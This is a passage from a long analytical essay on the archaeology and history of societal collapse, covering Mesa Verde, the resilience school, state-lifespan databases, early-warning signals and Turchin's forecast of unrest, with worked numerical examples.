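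People had been settling the region since about 600 and had lived through several long dry periods, including one from 1130 to 1160. But the population had grown until many of them had to farm land that produced a crop only when the rains were good, which left them vulnerable. A drought that began in 1275 triggered the collapse. As many as a third of the people were living on land that could not feed them and that would produce no maize in at least five of the next ten years.

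Their neighbours could not have made up the difference. What is now Mesa Verde National Park had about 15 people per square kilometre, and only about 15 per cent of the land was suitable for farming, so each person had roughly one hectare of farmland. A hectare yields about 173 kilograms of maize on average, and a person needs about 160. That leaves a surplus of 13 kilograms, so feeding one person who had nothing would have taken the surplus of about 12 others, even before the drought cut the harvest.

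The order in which people stopped building supports this explanation. They stopped cutting timber in about 1265 in south-east Utah, the driest part of the region, in about 1275 in the less dry Montezuma Valley, and in about 1280 on Mesa Verde, the wettest part. A drought would produce that order, but a war or a new religion could do so only by chance or because hunger had helped to start it. At the same time, the population rose in the Tewa Basin of New Mexico, some 400 kilometres to the south-east, where most of the migrants seem to have gone.

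Building in south-east Utah ended ten years before the drought of 1275, so that drought cannot have started the migration there. Ortman replies that the society was already struggling with earlier changes in the climate, and tree rings do show a dry period from 1220 to 1260. Researchers had also calculated that the region could still have grown enough maize for everyone. More recent experiments with maize gardens suggest that such calculations understate how much harvests varied from year to year, but the disagreement shows that researchers cannot estimate the food supply as precisely as they can date rainfall.

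Even so, the evidence that drought drove people out is strong. Food was measurably short, people left the driest land first and the wettest last, and the dates make coincidence unlikely. Any other explanation would have to account for all three.

Drought does not explain why everybody left, or why the farmers did not return when the rains did. As people left, the best-watered fields became available, so some farmers could have stayed. But raids had begun, and at least 40 people died in a battle at one village, Castle Rock. In other places, families burned their own houses with their belongings inside. According to the traditions of their descendants, leaders urged people to go, and Ortman thinks some of those who left may have had little choice. A few of the old and infirm stayed in the ruins of Sand Canyon, another village, and lived by hunting and scavenging.

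## What does the resilience school explain, and what does it miss?

The descendants of the Pueblo farmers who left Mesa Verde still live in the American Southwest. We can describe what happened at Mesa Verde both as the breakup of a society amid hunger and killing and as a move to better land, where many of the people rebuilt their lives and kept much of their culture. Many archaeologists now prefer the second description for Mesa Verde and most other famous collapses. They make up the resilience school, which studies how groups and institutions absorb a shock and keep or rebuild their main functions.

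The school's best-known book, *Questioning Collapse* (2009), began as a response to Diamond. *Do Civilizations Really Collapse?* (Powell 2008) describes a four-day seminar in Arizona where about a dozen scholars met to counter Diamond's ideas. They thought he had forced very different societies into a single story and neglected the role of culture. The archaeologists Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee turned the discussions into the book, a collection by fifteen authors on places from Easter Island to Rwanda.

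### The argument of *Questioning Collapse*

The argument starts with the living descendants of societies that popular writers had described as vanished, and the book includes photographs of them. In such cases, as with the Maya, a state ended but its people did not disappear.

The second step is to reinterpret the traces that a collapse leaves behind. Middleton notes that some archaeologists now regard an empty city, a change of crops or an end to royal monuments as adaptive strategies rather than symptoms of failure. Farmers solve a problem when they leave dry land for wetter land, or when they stop feeding a court that gives them little in return. Tainter still uses the word "collapse", but he also thinks that it can remove burdens that are no longer worth bearing.

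Finally, the authors argue that the wrong people get blamed in stories of societies destroying themselves. Some of the worst losses, such as those on Easter Island and Hispaniola, followed the arrival of Europeans.

Diamond reviewed the book for Nature in February 2010 without telling readers that the book was largely a criticism of his work. McAnany, Yoffee and their publisher protested, with good reason. But his main objection was sound. He argued that it makes no sense to call a society resilient if everyone in it died, or if most of its people vanished and the rest lost writing and government for centuries. McAnany and Yoffee replied that writers on collapse keep confusing great social change with "the notion of biological extinction".

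They are right about the confusion, but living descendants prove only that some people survived. If nine people in ten die and the surviving population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, it returns to its old size in about 460 years, and its descendants may eventually number in the millions. The existence of the modern Maya is therefore compatible with a disaster in which most of their ancestors' neighbours died.

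The second step is the weakest, because refugees move too. Archaeologists need evidence that the people who moved did better afterwards to show that moving was a successful adaptation. There is some for Mesa Verde. *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples, 2018) cites a comparison with the northern Rio Grande, where many of the migrants settled. Violence generally went with food shortages around Mesa Verde but not on the Rio Grande, apparently because people there had developed stronger communities and customs that kept the peace.

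### One collapse, several aftermaths

Some researchers also argue that the famous collapses were slower and milder than they look. Lawler (2010), in *Collapse? What Collapse?*, reports on a meeting in Cambridge where several of them presented evidence. The Egyptologist Miroslav Barta said that power had been moving from Egypt's kings to its regions long before the Old Kingdom ended, and that peasants might never have noticed the change. Harvey Weiss, who blames a severe drought, answered that "it's hard to eat when there is no food". Elizabeth Graham found no evidence of crisis at Maya towns near the coast of Belize, where skeletons show no sign that diets got worse. Stephen Houston, who digs inland in Guatemala, insisted that "there absolutely is a collapse". Graham and Houston could both be right, since they work in different places.

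This variety is why Sharratt objects that an emphasis on continuity can be as misleading as talk of apocalypse. The city of Tiwanaku, near Lake Titicaca in Bolivia, is an example. According to *The center cannot hold*, a study of the city's chronology, people there stopped using its typical red pottery in about 1040. People at two smaller sites closer to the lake used it for several more generations. Some people also kept farming the raised fields near the city after its last permanent residents had left. In Moquegua, near the Pacific, new styles replaced the old ones almost immediately. The study warns against treating the remaining farmers as evidence that the state survived or that it collapsed slowly.

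A natural disaster can also have effects too mixed to sum up as "apocalypse" or "survival". About 7,300 years ago, a huge volcanic eruption struck southern Japan. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* finds that the eruption emptied southern and central Kyushu, in some areas for a long time, while populations elsewhere in the archipelago fared differently.

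### Do frequent crises make people more resilient?

A collection of case studies cannot show how common resilience was, or what produced it. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) looked for a general pattern by reanalysing radiocarbon dates from 16 regions, including the Yukon, Korea and South Africa, spanning 30,000 years. As in the Easter Island studies, the team used the summed dates as a proxy for population. They fitted a curve of steady growth to each region and counted a downturn wherever the summed dates fell significantly below it. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

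They gave each downturn two scores. If b is the population index at the start, x its lowest value and e its value at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

A population that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end of the downturn scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. A score of 1 would mean no fall for resistance and a full recovery for resilience.

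Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that people learned from each crisis and passed the knowledge on.

The finding is interesting, but this is another case of selection on the outcome. The team left out published studies that reported no downturns, so the sample could not include a population that seldom faced trouble and never declined. Such a population would count against their conclusion.

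The other problem is how they measured frequency. They divided each downturn's place in the region's sequence by the downturn's length in years, then multiplied by 1,000. By this formula, a region's fifth downturn has a frequency of 100 per millennium if it lasts 50 years and only 10 if it lasts 500, although four downturns came before it in both cases. The published figures fit this reading. The South African region with the highest frequency had 17 downturns in 9,950 years, fewer than two per millennium. But its median score on a logarithmic scale is 2.41, which corresponds to at least 11 per millennium with natural logarithms and more than 250 with logarithms to base 10.

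Short downturns have less time to become deep, so they would tend to score as both frequent and well resisted even if nobody had learned anything from the past. It is unclear how much of the result this explains. Counting the downturns in, say, the previous 2,000 years would avoid this problem.

Even if the pattern is real, the recoveries it describes often took several generations. The New York Times (2024) reported that Riris was reluctant to draw advice from the pattern. The historian John Haldon told the newspaper that findings on such a long timescale would not help with present decisions.

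### Looking for disasters, and looking for survivors

The historian Dagomar Degroot led a 2021 critique in *Nature* of research on climate and society. In *Little Ice Age Lessons*, he explains what led him to it. He had expected to find that the Dutch Republic suffered in the Little Ice Age, a cool period between about the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. When the evidence was much more mixed, he began to wonder whether historians had overlooked other societies that coped.

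He concluded that many of them had set out to find disasters. They had also relied on poorly dated climate records, treated whole societies as equally vulnerable and failed to explain how a change in the weather led to a political crisis. One popular book overstated the global cooling about tenfold.

Degroot and a colleague also compared climate records with the prices of staple crops in China, India and parts of Europe. They found no link between prices and decade-to-decade trends in temperature or rainfall. Unusual rainfall coincided with higher prices only in a few extreme years. These findings would be surprising if bad weather usually caused trouble by making food more expensive. The team left them out of the article, partly for lack of space. Some members also had doubts about them because the price records were patchy and trade can hold down grain prices where the harvest has failed.

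However, Degroot chose his own cases in much the same way as the historians he criticised. He asked colleagues for examples of resilience, mainly from regions that others had linked to disaster. Such examples can refute the claim that a cooler climate always brought ruin, but they cannot show how often people coped. To his credit, Degroot reports that many of the team's case studies, including his own, at first had the same faults the team was criticising.

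### Whose resilience?

Degroot also points out that some recent definitions of resilience are broad enough to include any response to a shock, even collapse. Under these definitions, people who stay have endured, people who leave have adapted, and people whose government falls have shed a burden. No excavation could produce evidence against a theory this broad. Middleton similarly criticizes writers who use resilience to explain both why a society collapsed and why it did not.

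A claim of resilience is testable only if it specifies who kept what, and for how long. "Tiwanaku was resilient" is too vague to test, but archaeologists know what evidence would settle whether farmers near Tiwanaku kept their raised fields in use for a century after the state fell.

Whether a society was resilient depends on which group is meant, because one group often survives at another's expense. *The Social Burden of Resilience* (Izdebski, Mordechai and White, 2018) describes three crises in which an empire survived. In the sixth century the Roman city of Antioch, in what is now southern Turkey, suffered more than 36 disasters, including earthquakes, plague and a Persian attack. The emperors paid to rebuild it. They seem to have done little for Apamea, 90 kilometres to the south, whose citizens surrendered whenever an enemy threatened them. Apamea's rich families eventually left for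 Constantinople, and people from the surrounding area moved into their houses.

The second crisis came in the Byzantine Empire after the long winter of 927–928, when hungry peasants sold their land for food or money. The buyers were mostly officials, whom the emperor paid in gold. He restricted such sales in 934, mainly to protect his tax revenue, but too late to reverse the shift in land ownership.

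The third was worse. From 1591 to 1596 central Anatolia had one of its severest droughts in a thousand years. The Ottoman government was soon at war with the Habsburgs and demanded more food and livestock from the provinces that were suffering most. Rebellion followed. Some tax records suggest that many parts of Anatolia lost at least half their households between the 1580s and the 1630s. This was a catastrophe for the peasants, but a historian who studies the state will call it resilience because the dynasty survived until the twentieth century.

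Trade can have a similar effect. Grist's *Did climate change cause societies to collapse?* reports that Dutch merchants in the seventeenth century imported grain from around the Baltic and sold it at a large profit in other parts of Europe where bad weather had caused shortages.

### Rome's pots, roofs and cattle

Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) uses evidence from ordinary homes and farms, which makes it the best answer to supporters of the resilience school, who often say that collapse mainly hurt the elite. Under the empire, people of modest means ate from well-made pottery that workshops produced in bulk and merchants carried for hundreds of miles. After the western empire fell, such pottery became scarce in much of the region, and potters in Britain stopped using the wheel. Tiles had covered barns and cottages in Roman Italy, but later builders relied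 mostly on wood and thatch. Cattle bones show that the animals grew larger in Roman times and then became smaller than they had been before the Roman conquest.

People who had been able to buy a good cooking pot no longer could, which is hard to describe as a mere change of style. Archaeologists may underestimate how comfortable the later houses were, because pots and tiles survive while wooden bowls and thatch rot. Farmers may also have kept smaller cattle because they no longer had armies and cities to supply. But neither point explains why so many useful goods disappeared at once.

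The decline was also uneven. Much of the eastern Mediterranean stayed prosperous for another century or more. Lawler reports that in north-eastern England, some villages kept Roman habits while their neighbours quickly gave up Latin, Roman kitchenware and Roman building methods.

### Were ordinary people better off?

Luke Kemp, an existential risk researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* that collapse was terrible for elites but often good for everyone else. In his view, most states were systems for extracting wealth by force, so their subjects gained when the states fell. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* sets out Kemp's evidence, which includes people's heights during and after Roman rule, the Greek revival after the Mycenaean palaces fell, the Black Death and modern Somalia.

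Height is the best of these, because children who are hungry or often ill grow less. People in the lands that Rome would conquer had been getting taller, but this trend stopped as the empire expanded and resumed around the Mediterranean only after the empire declined. Kemp calculates that by the end of the western empire people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. No trend in height can continue for ever, so this comparison probably exaggerates the harm.

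Kemp's account of people growing taller may well be compatible with Ward-Perkins's account of households growing poorer. There were fewer mouths to feed, and towns were smaller and less crowded, so survivors could have had more milk and meat and caught fewer diseases even as their roofs and pots got worse.

Averages like these also leave out the dead. Suppose 100 farmers produce 1,000 sacks of grain, or 10 each. Half die, and the other 50 keep the best fields and produce 700 sacks, or 14 each. The survivors are 40 per cent better off, but hardly anyone would choose to live through such a disaster. The Black Death was a disaster of this kind, and it eventually reduced inequality in Europe. But most states survived it, so it is poor evidence about the fall of governments.

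The remaining examples are weaker. Athens became a democracy some 700 years after the Mycenaean palaces fell, too late to benefit anyone who lived through their destruction. In Somalia, Kemp says, maternal mortality and extreme poverty fell substantially in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. But a famine killed some 200,000 people in the first two years, and comparing the beginning and end of the decade leaves out those deaths.

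Hegmon and Peeples ran a more systematic test, comparing 18 major social changes, ten in the American Southwest and eight among the Norse of the North Atlantic. Specialists scored each change from 0 to 1 on institutional breakdown, population loss and seven kinds of harm to people's security, such as hunger, violence and growing inequality. In the six cases with severe institutional breakdown, the seven harm scores add up to 3.4 on average, compared with 1.4 in the other twelve.

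Part of this difference arises because one of the seven harms, the disintegration of communities, is nearly the same thing as institutional breakdown and loss of population. Without that harm, the averages are 2.5 and 1.1 out of six, so collapse was still associated with much more hardship. Hegmon and Peeples acknowledge that the hardship may have caused some of the breakdowns.

Kemp could fairly reply that these were mostly small farming communities, which had no emperor to escape, but that limits how widely his claim applies. And among the Hohokam of Arizona, some people gained much more power over others during both breakdowns in the study.

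Kemp is right that a collapse could free people from taxes and forced labour, and the villagers who moved into the mansions of Apamea probably didn't regret the change much. But he overstates how often people benefited. His claim is most convincing when rulers had taken a great deal and given little back, few people died, and we judge the results at least a generation later.

### What let people recover

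People who recovered usually had somewhere to go. Degroot told Grist that Indigenous groups had adapted well to changes in climate because they could migrate or use different resources. The Pueblo farmers could move to the Rio Grande, and the rich of Apamea could move to Constantinople. Conversely, Kemp argues that harsh states arose on "caged land", where deserts, seas or walls made leaving difficult.

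In most ancient societies, most people also grew, herded or caught their own food, so they could carry on without a king or a market. The farmers who kept Tiwanaku's raised fields in use had the water, seed and experience they needed without the city. City dwellers were less secure. When an earthquake wrecked Berytus, now Beirut, in 551, potters and glassmakers were soon at work again, but the city's famous law school and silk industry never recovered.

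Help from places that had escaped the disaster was at least as important. Antioch could rebuild because the emperors had revenue from elsewhere. Izdebski and colleagues compare it with Messina in Sicily, where an earthquake in 1908 killed about half of the 150,000 inhabitants. Cheap land and state-funded jobs drew so many newcomers that 13 years later the population was 18 per cent larger than before the earthquake. The Ottomans got through several local droughts between the 1560s and the 1580s by cutting taxes in the affected districts and sending grain from others. In the 1590s, drought, cold, cattle disease and war coincided, and too little was left over to send. An AI-driven disaster might affect every region at once, and then there would be no unaffected places to send help.

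How people organised themselves also mattered. Hegmon and Peeples found that societies with strong communities tended to keep more of their people and institutions, although stable institutions may also have kept communities strong. They cite the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who compared 33 ancient societies that had faced climate disasters and found that those where more people took part in government were more resilient.

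## Can collapse be predicted from data on past states?

Peregrine compared 33 societies, but other researchers have collected data on hundreds, hoping to learn what usually comes before a collapse and perhaps to recognise the signs in time. Much of this work belongs to cliodynamics, a field that Peter Turchin, a former ecologist, named in 2003. Researchers in the field turn theories about history into mathematical models and compare the models with data.

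### Turning states into data

To build a database, researchers choose a unit, such as a state, and record the same facts about each one. The best-known database, Seshat, covers more than 860 political units and includes data on their size, hierarchy, infrastructure and weapons.

Somebody has to judge what to enter, and for early societies the right entry is often unknown. How researchers treat those gaps can reverse a result. In 2019 several of the people who built Seshat reported in *Nature* that societies became complex before they believed in gods who enforce morality. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, critics found that most of the relevant entries were missing, and that the team had treated the gaps as evidence that the belief was absent. When the critics used only the observed data, they got the opposite result.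 *Nature* published a retraction in 2021.

The Mortality of States database (MOROS) is simpler, since it mainly records when states began and ended. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) defines a state as a set of central institutions that "coercively extract resources" from the people of a territory and impose rules on them. The database has more than 440 entries, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021. Kemp, its creator, left out 30 political units, including the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, because he was unsure whether they were states or because experts disagreed too much about their dates. That was sensible, but it means the database lacks several of the cases that people argue about most.

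An "end" in MOROS can also be just a change in the form of government, like Rome's from republic to empire, or a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Tainter would not call either a collapse unless the society also lost complexity. Kemp admits that the dates reflect rough agreement among experts, who seldom explain what they mean by the end of a state. He hopes to separate collapses from changes of ruler in a later version of MOROS.

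### Do states weaken with age?

Kemp and five co-workers used these lifespans to ask whether states become more fragile as they get older. They borrowed a method, survival analysis, that medical researchers use to study deaths and engineers use to study broken machines. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the risk that a state will end at a given age if it has lasted that long. If S(t) is the share of states that survive to age t, and f(t) is the share of the original group that ends per year at that age, then the hazard rate is

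h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The table follows 1,000 invented states.

| Age in years | States at the start | Ended in that century | Share that ended | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 1,000 | 200 | 20 per cent | 0.22 per cent |
| 100–200 | 800 | 320 | 40 per cent | 0.51 per cent |
| 200–300 | 480 | 240 | 50 per cent | 0.69 per cent |
| 300–400 | 240 | 120 | 50 per cent | 0.69 per cent |

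A state in its fourth century is more than twice as likely to end as a state in its first. The total number that end is lower in the fourth century only because fewer states last that long.

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then stayed roughly level. They analysed 324 states from the MOROS database and 291 political units from Seshat, and both databases showed this pattern, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). By contrast, a person's risk of dying keeps doubling about every six or seven years, and hardly anyone lives past 100, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

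An earlier study of 42 ancient empires, by Samuel Arbesman, found that an empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end as one that had lasted 20. The two results may not conflict, because 42 lifespans are probably too few to reveal a gradual change in risk with age.

The new finding fits Tainter's theory, but also others. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible reasons for the pattern, and start and end dates are not enough to distinguish between them. Some states may have ended without weakening first. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which later states typically lasted about 200 years before an internal crisis, but only 30 per cent of all states ended that way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest.

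The plateau in risk after 200 years is ambiguous too. If the most fragile states end early, the survivors are sturdier than average, which lowers the group's risk, so the group's hazard rate could stay flat even if each surviving state keeps weakening.

### The states that nobody recorded

Young states may look safe only because the ones that failed quickly are missing from the data. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests several reasons they could be missing. A state that lasted ten years leaves little for archaeologists to find. Historians may call it a revolt or an interlude, as they often do with the eleven-year English republic. Seshat's researchers also mostly sampled every 100 years, so they could easily miss a state that rose and fell between two sampling dates.

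Suppose every state has a 0.5 per cent risk of ending each year, whatever its age. About 22 per cent would end within 50 years of forming. If researchers recorded only the states that existed at the turn of a century, their database would include 11 per cent of the states that lasted 11 years and half of those that lasted 50. Only about 7 per cent of the states in the database would have ended within 50 years, so the researchers would wrongly conclude that young states were unusually secure.

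Wand tested a more general version of this idea. He assumed a constant yearly risk, λ, and a chance of being recorded that grows with a state's lifespan at a rate μ. The number of recorded states that lasted t years is then proportional to

e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−μt)).

This fitted the MOROS data about as well as the ageing model did, and the Seshat data slightly less well. He says the data cannot yet rule out a simpler explanation, not that the ageing result is wrong. A rise in risk that continues well into a state's second century would be harder to explain this way, because a state that lasted 150 years is difficult to overlook.

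Evidence from modern Africa gives Wand's explanation some support. *Cliophysics*, a 2010 study of how long African political systems last, found that in some countries the risk of a system ending was high at first, then fell, and later rose again. Modern records include governments that lasted only a few months, so this early risk is visible in them. But many of these states were also founded in unusual circumstances, after colonial rule ended. Other databases would miss the early risk because of how they select states. *Cliopatria*, a 2025 database of political units and their borders, reports that most large states lasted just a few centuries, but that figure covers only those that survived for at least 50 years.

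The states in these databases are not independent of one another either. One empire often ends because another conquers it, and around 1200 BC several neighbours fell within a few decades. If 324 states belong to groups of six, and the correlation between fates within each group is 0.3, they contain only as much information as

324 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) ≈ 130

independent states. The figures for the groups are invented, but any such links make a result less certain than the number of entries suggests.

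### Did Pueblo builders leave a warning?

Knowing a state's age would not help much to predict whether it was about to fall. Some researchers have looked instead for changes in a society's behaviour shortly before it breaks down. Their idea comes from the study of lakes, climates and other systems that can shift abruptly. Near the point where such a shift happens, called a tipping point, a system tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances. This change is known as critical slowing down.

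A simple equation shows how this could be detected. Let x be the distance from normal in a given year, and suppose that

x(next year) = a × x(this year) + random shocks.

If a, the fraction of a shock that remains after a year, is 0.2, a shock of 100 shrinks to 20 after one year and 4 after two. If a is 0.8, it is still 33 after five years. As a increases, each year resembles the last more closely, so the autocorrelation rises. New shocks also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the fluctuations become larger. Their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), which is 2.7 times as great when a is 0.8 as when it is 0.2.

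Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, looked for rises in autocorrelation and variance in the dated timbers of the American Southwest. They counted the trees that people felled for building each year between about 500 and 1300. Construction rose and collapsed several times, and the team studied five of the collapses. They removed the long-term trend from each period of building, then measured autocorrelation and variance within a window, usually 60 years long, that they moved forward one year at a time. Both rose before four of the five collapses. The team compared the autocorrelation with that in 1,000 randomised versions of each record and estimated the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at 0.0038.

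Bad harvests alone did not explain when collapses happened. Severe ones occurred throughout the record without a collapse, and in one case construction declined before the drought began. This supports the view that a society's vulnerability determines which shocks do serious harm.

The exception is the most famous case, the final departure from the Mesa Verde region in the late thirteenth century. The signals rose before a sharp drop in building in 1217 but were erratic after that. The last period was short, so the team had to use a 20-year window, and random variation may have hidden a warning. They think it more likely that this collapse differed from the others and was caused mostly by drought and outside pressure. A strong enough shock can presumably cause a society to collapse even if it has not been weakening, and then there is no gradual change to detect.

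Construction was growing in all of the other four periods, which may explain part of the rise. When people built little, the yearly count depended heavily on which few beams happened to survive, and this randomness would have hidden any link between one year's count and the next. As the number of beams grew, the link would have become easier to see, even if people recovered from shocks as quickly as before. The fluctuations would also have grown with the count. The randomised records did not reproduce this growth, so comparing them with the real ones would not reveal the problem.

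The team also relied on hindsight, because they chose the date of each collapse by looking at the graph and then analysed the years leading up to it. A forecaster in 1100 would not have known where to end the analysis. To find out whether the method could have helped, someone would have to set a rule for raising the alarm, apply it to each year using only earlier data, and count the false alarms.

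A warning signal also would not show what kind of change was coming. In *Early warning signals of social transformation* (2016), Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues compared the catastrophic change at Mesa Verde with a change in the Zuni area, where people reorganised their society but kept much of it. They note that warning signals may occur before either kind of change.

### Turchin's forecast of unrest

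In 2010 Turchin published a short letter in Nature forecasting that political unrest would probably increase in the United States and western Europe over the following ten years. This forecast is the best-known prediction from cliodynamics.

He relied on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone had developed to explain early modern revolutions. The theory is meant to forecast the slow pressures that lead to a crisis, but not the sudden events that set it off. The three pressures are that ordinary people become poorer relative to the economy as a whole, too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions, and the state runs into debt and loses public trust. Poor and angry people then find leaders among the disappointed members of the elite, while the government is too weak to control or satisfy them.

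Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula for the resulting Political Stress Indicator:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress.

Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall behind output per person, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The formula multiplies its three parts together, so a 20 per cent rise in each raises the total by 73 per cent.

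The elite part matters most, and it is also the weakest. Let e be the size of the elite relative to the population, ε its average income relative to output per person, w the relative wage and λ the share of people in the labour force. If government jobs stay a constant share of the population, the elite part is proportional to e/ε. The model assumes that the elite divides whatever workers do not receive, so that ε = (1 − λw)/e. Substituting this gives

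e² / (1 − λw).

In Turchin's model, political stress quadruples if the elite doubles in size while wages stay the same. But Turchin calculated elite numbers (e) from wages instead of counting the elite, assuming that more people join it whenever wages are low.

Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, replaced these calculated values with measured ones. She measured the size of the elite by the share of American households earning more than $150,000, and its income by the share of national income going to the richest fifth. In Turchin's model, elite incomes peaked in about 1987 and then fell steeply. The measured incomes kept rising, and the stress indicator computed from them stayed flat instead of rising sharply after 2010. A second version of the indicator, which used law students and the pay of law graduates, was also mostly flat.

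Turchin could answer that a fifth of the population is too large a group to be an elite. The income share of a fixed fifth also cannot show whether a growing number of rivals are each getting less. But the burden of proof is still on him, because his forecast of a steep rise depended on elite numbers that nobody had checked.

### Was the forecast a fair test?

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev concluded in 2020 that the forecast had been accurate. They used an archive that counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations and riots of more than about 100 people. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and also rose sharply in Britain.

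Turchin deserves some credit for this. He wrote the forecast down in advance, and it went against the trend, since unrest in these countries had been falling for decades. He also avoided a common forecasting mistake by leaving out the triggers. His theory could not have predicted the Covid-19 pandemic or the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police, which set off the protests of 2020.

The success is weaker evidence for the theory if unrest was likely to rise anyway. Suppose somebody gives the theory a 30 per cent chance of being right, and thinks a rise was 90 per cent likely if the theory is right and 20 per cent likely if it is wrong. The success should raise their confidence in the theory to 66 per cent. If they instead thought a rise was 50 per cent likely even if the theory is wrong, their confidence should rise only to 44 per cent.

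The second figure looks closer to the truth. Unrest was already so rare in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall, and the world had just been through a financial crisis. The forecast included no estimate of how much unrest would increase or how likely an increase was. It also covered ten years, so a small increase at any time might have seemed to confirm it.

The results from other countries add only limited evidence. Protest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, but nobody had a full model for those countries. It rose at almost the same time everywhere, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps the aftermath of the crisis or the spread of protest from one country to the next. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that cases in a closely connected world are not truly independent.

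Georgescu found that relative wages, public debt, the share of young adults and distrust in government together explained only about 18 per cent of the year-to-year variation in American demonstrations. She thinks inequality may have contributed to the recent unrest, but she attributes that inequality mainly to automation and global trade, not to a surplus of workers, which is the theory's explanation.

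Most of the theory's historical support comes from crises, such as the English Civil War and the French Revolution. This is selection on the outcome again, because studying only crises cannot show how often the same pressures built up without causing one. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 35 works on the theory, of which 16 applied it to a case and only two tested it. A team led by Daniel Hoyer compared 168 historical crises and found that their consequences were largely unrelated to one another, so there was no typical crisis. A society may also go through much unrest without collapsing, so predicting collapse would take more than a perfect forecast of riots.

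### Kemp's case against inequality

Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025), the book that says collapse was often good for ordinary people, uses MOROS and Seshat to argue more broadly that states fall for much the same reason everywhere. In his account, a small group gains control through violence and takes wealth from everyone else. As inequality grows, rivals within the elite fight over that wealth, corruption spreads and the public loses its reasons to support the state. A drought or an invasion that a more equal society would have survived can then bring the state down. Kemp recommends taxing wealth and giving more power to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

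Wismayer reports Kemp's complaint that earlier writers relied on a few "cherry-picked" cases, often islands or other isolated places. Kemp's approach improves on theirs in that respect. Georgescu also cites some modern support for the theory, a comparison of 71 countries in which greater inequality led to more political instability.

But MOROS cannot establish the central argument. Kemp told Wismayer that the states in his data were all dominance hierarchies, in which one group rules by its ability to inflict violence. His definition of a state already requires coercion and the extraction of resources, so every state in the database meets that description, whether it lasted 20 years or 500. A feature that all of them share cannot explain why some ended sooner than others. To explain that, Kemp would need to measure inequality in many states at several points in their history and check whether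 it rose before they fell. MOROS contains no such measurements, and they would be hard to get. *Goliath's Curse* (2026), in Peace Magazine, notes that 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in those millennia are missing from the historical record.

Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, had already raised a similar objection to theories that explain collapse by class conflict. Tension between rich and poor and mismanagement by elites exist in almost every complex society for most of its history. Anyone who blames a collapse on the last outbreak of conflict has to explain why earlier outbreaks did not cause one. Kemp can reply that inequality builds up over time, which would fit the ageing result, but Wand's explanation would account for the same pattern without ageing.

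### A model without data

A 2014 mathematical model by Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay seems to supply the missing mechanism. It divides an imaginary society into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who do none but consume several times as much per person. It tracks the size of both groups, a stock of natural resources and a store of wealth. When wealth runs short, the commoners go hungry first. With enough inequality, their numbers fall until too few remain to feed the elites, and the society collapses. This can happen even while natural resources are plentiful. With less inequality and moderate use of resources, the society can settle into a steady state. Newspapers reported the work as a warning about industrial civilisation.

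Tainter objected scathingly that the modellers had not defined collapse, and that nobody had shown that elite consumption had brought down any ancient society. His criticism is fair if the model is meant to explain history. The collapse in the model follows from its rules, and different rules could prevent it, such as one that made the elite cut its consumption as soon as supplies ran low.

The model shows only that extreme inequality could be enough to destroy a society without environmental damage, if people behaved as the equations assume. That is a useful reply to anyone who thinks such a collapse is impossible. But the model cannot show whether any society has worked this way, or how likely ours is to do so.

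Models with little data are often better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. If a mechanism fails to produce the known pattern in a reasonable model, there is good reason to doubt it, but a mechanism that succeeds is still only a possible explanation. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos cite a model by Dániel Kondor and Turchin, who asked whether exhausted soil could explain the rise and fall of early farming populations and concluded that it could not.

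### Signs of decline in societies that survived

The anthropologist Bennet Bronson pointed out that the supposed signs of decline, such as corruption, heavy taxes and quarrels at court, also appear in societies that did not collapse. Roman extends the point to earthquakes, invasions and wars, which many societies had survived before they fell.

An example with invented figures shows how misleading such signs can be. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states will collapse within the next 50 years, and that a warning sign appears in 80 per cent of those 50, which is about the success rate of the Pueblo signals, but also in 30 per cent of the others. The sign would then appear in 40 states that collapse and 285 that don't, so only about 12 per cent of the states with the sign would collapse within that period.

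| | Collapses within 50 years | Does not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 40 | 285 | 325 |
| Sign absent | 10 | 665 | 675 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

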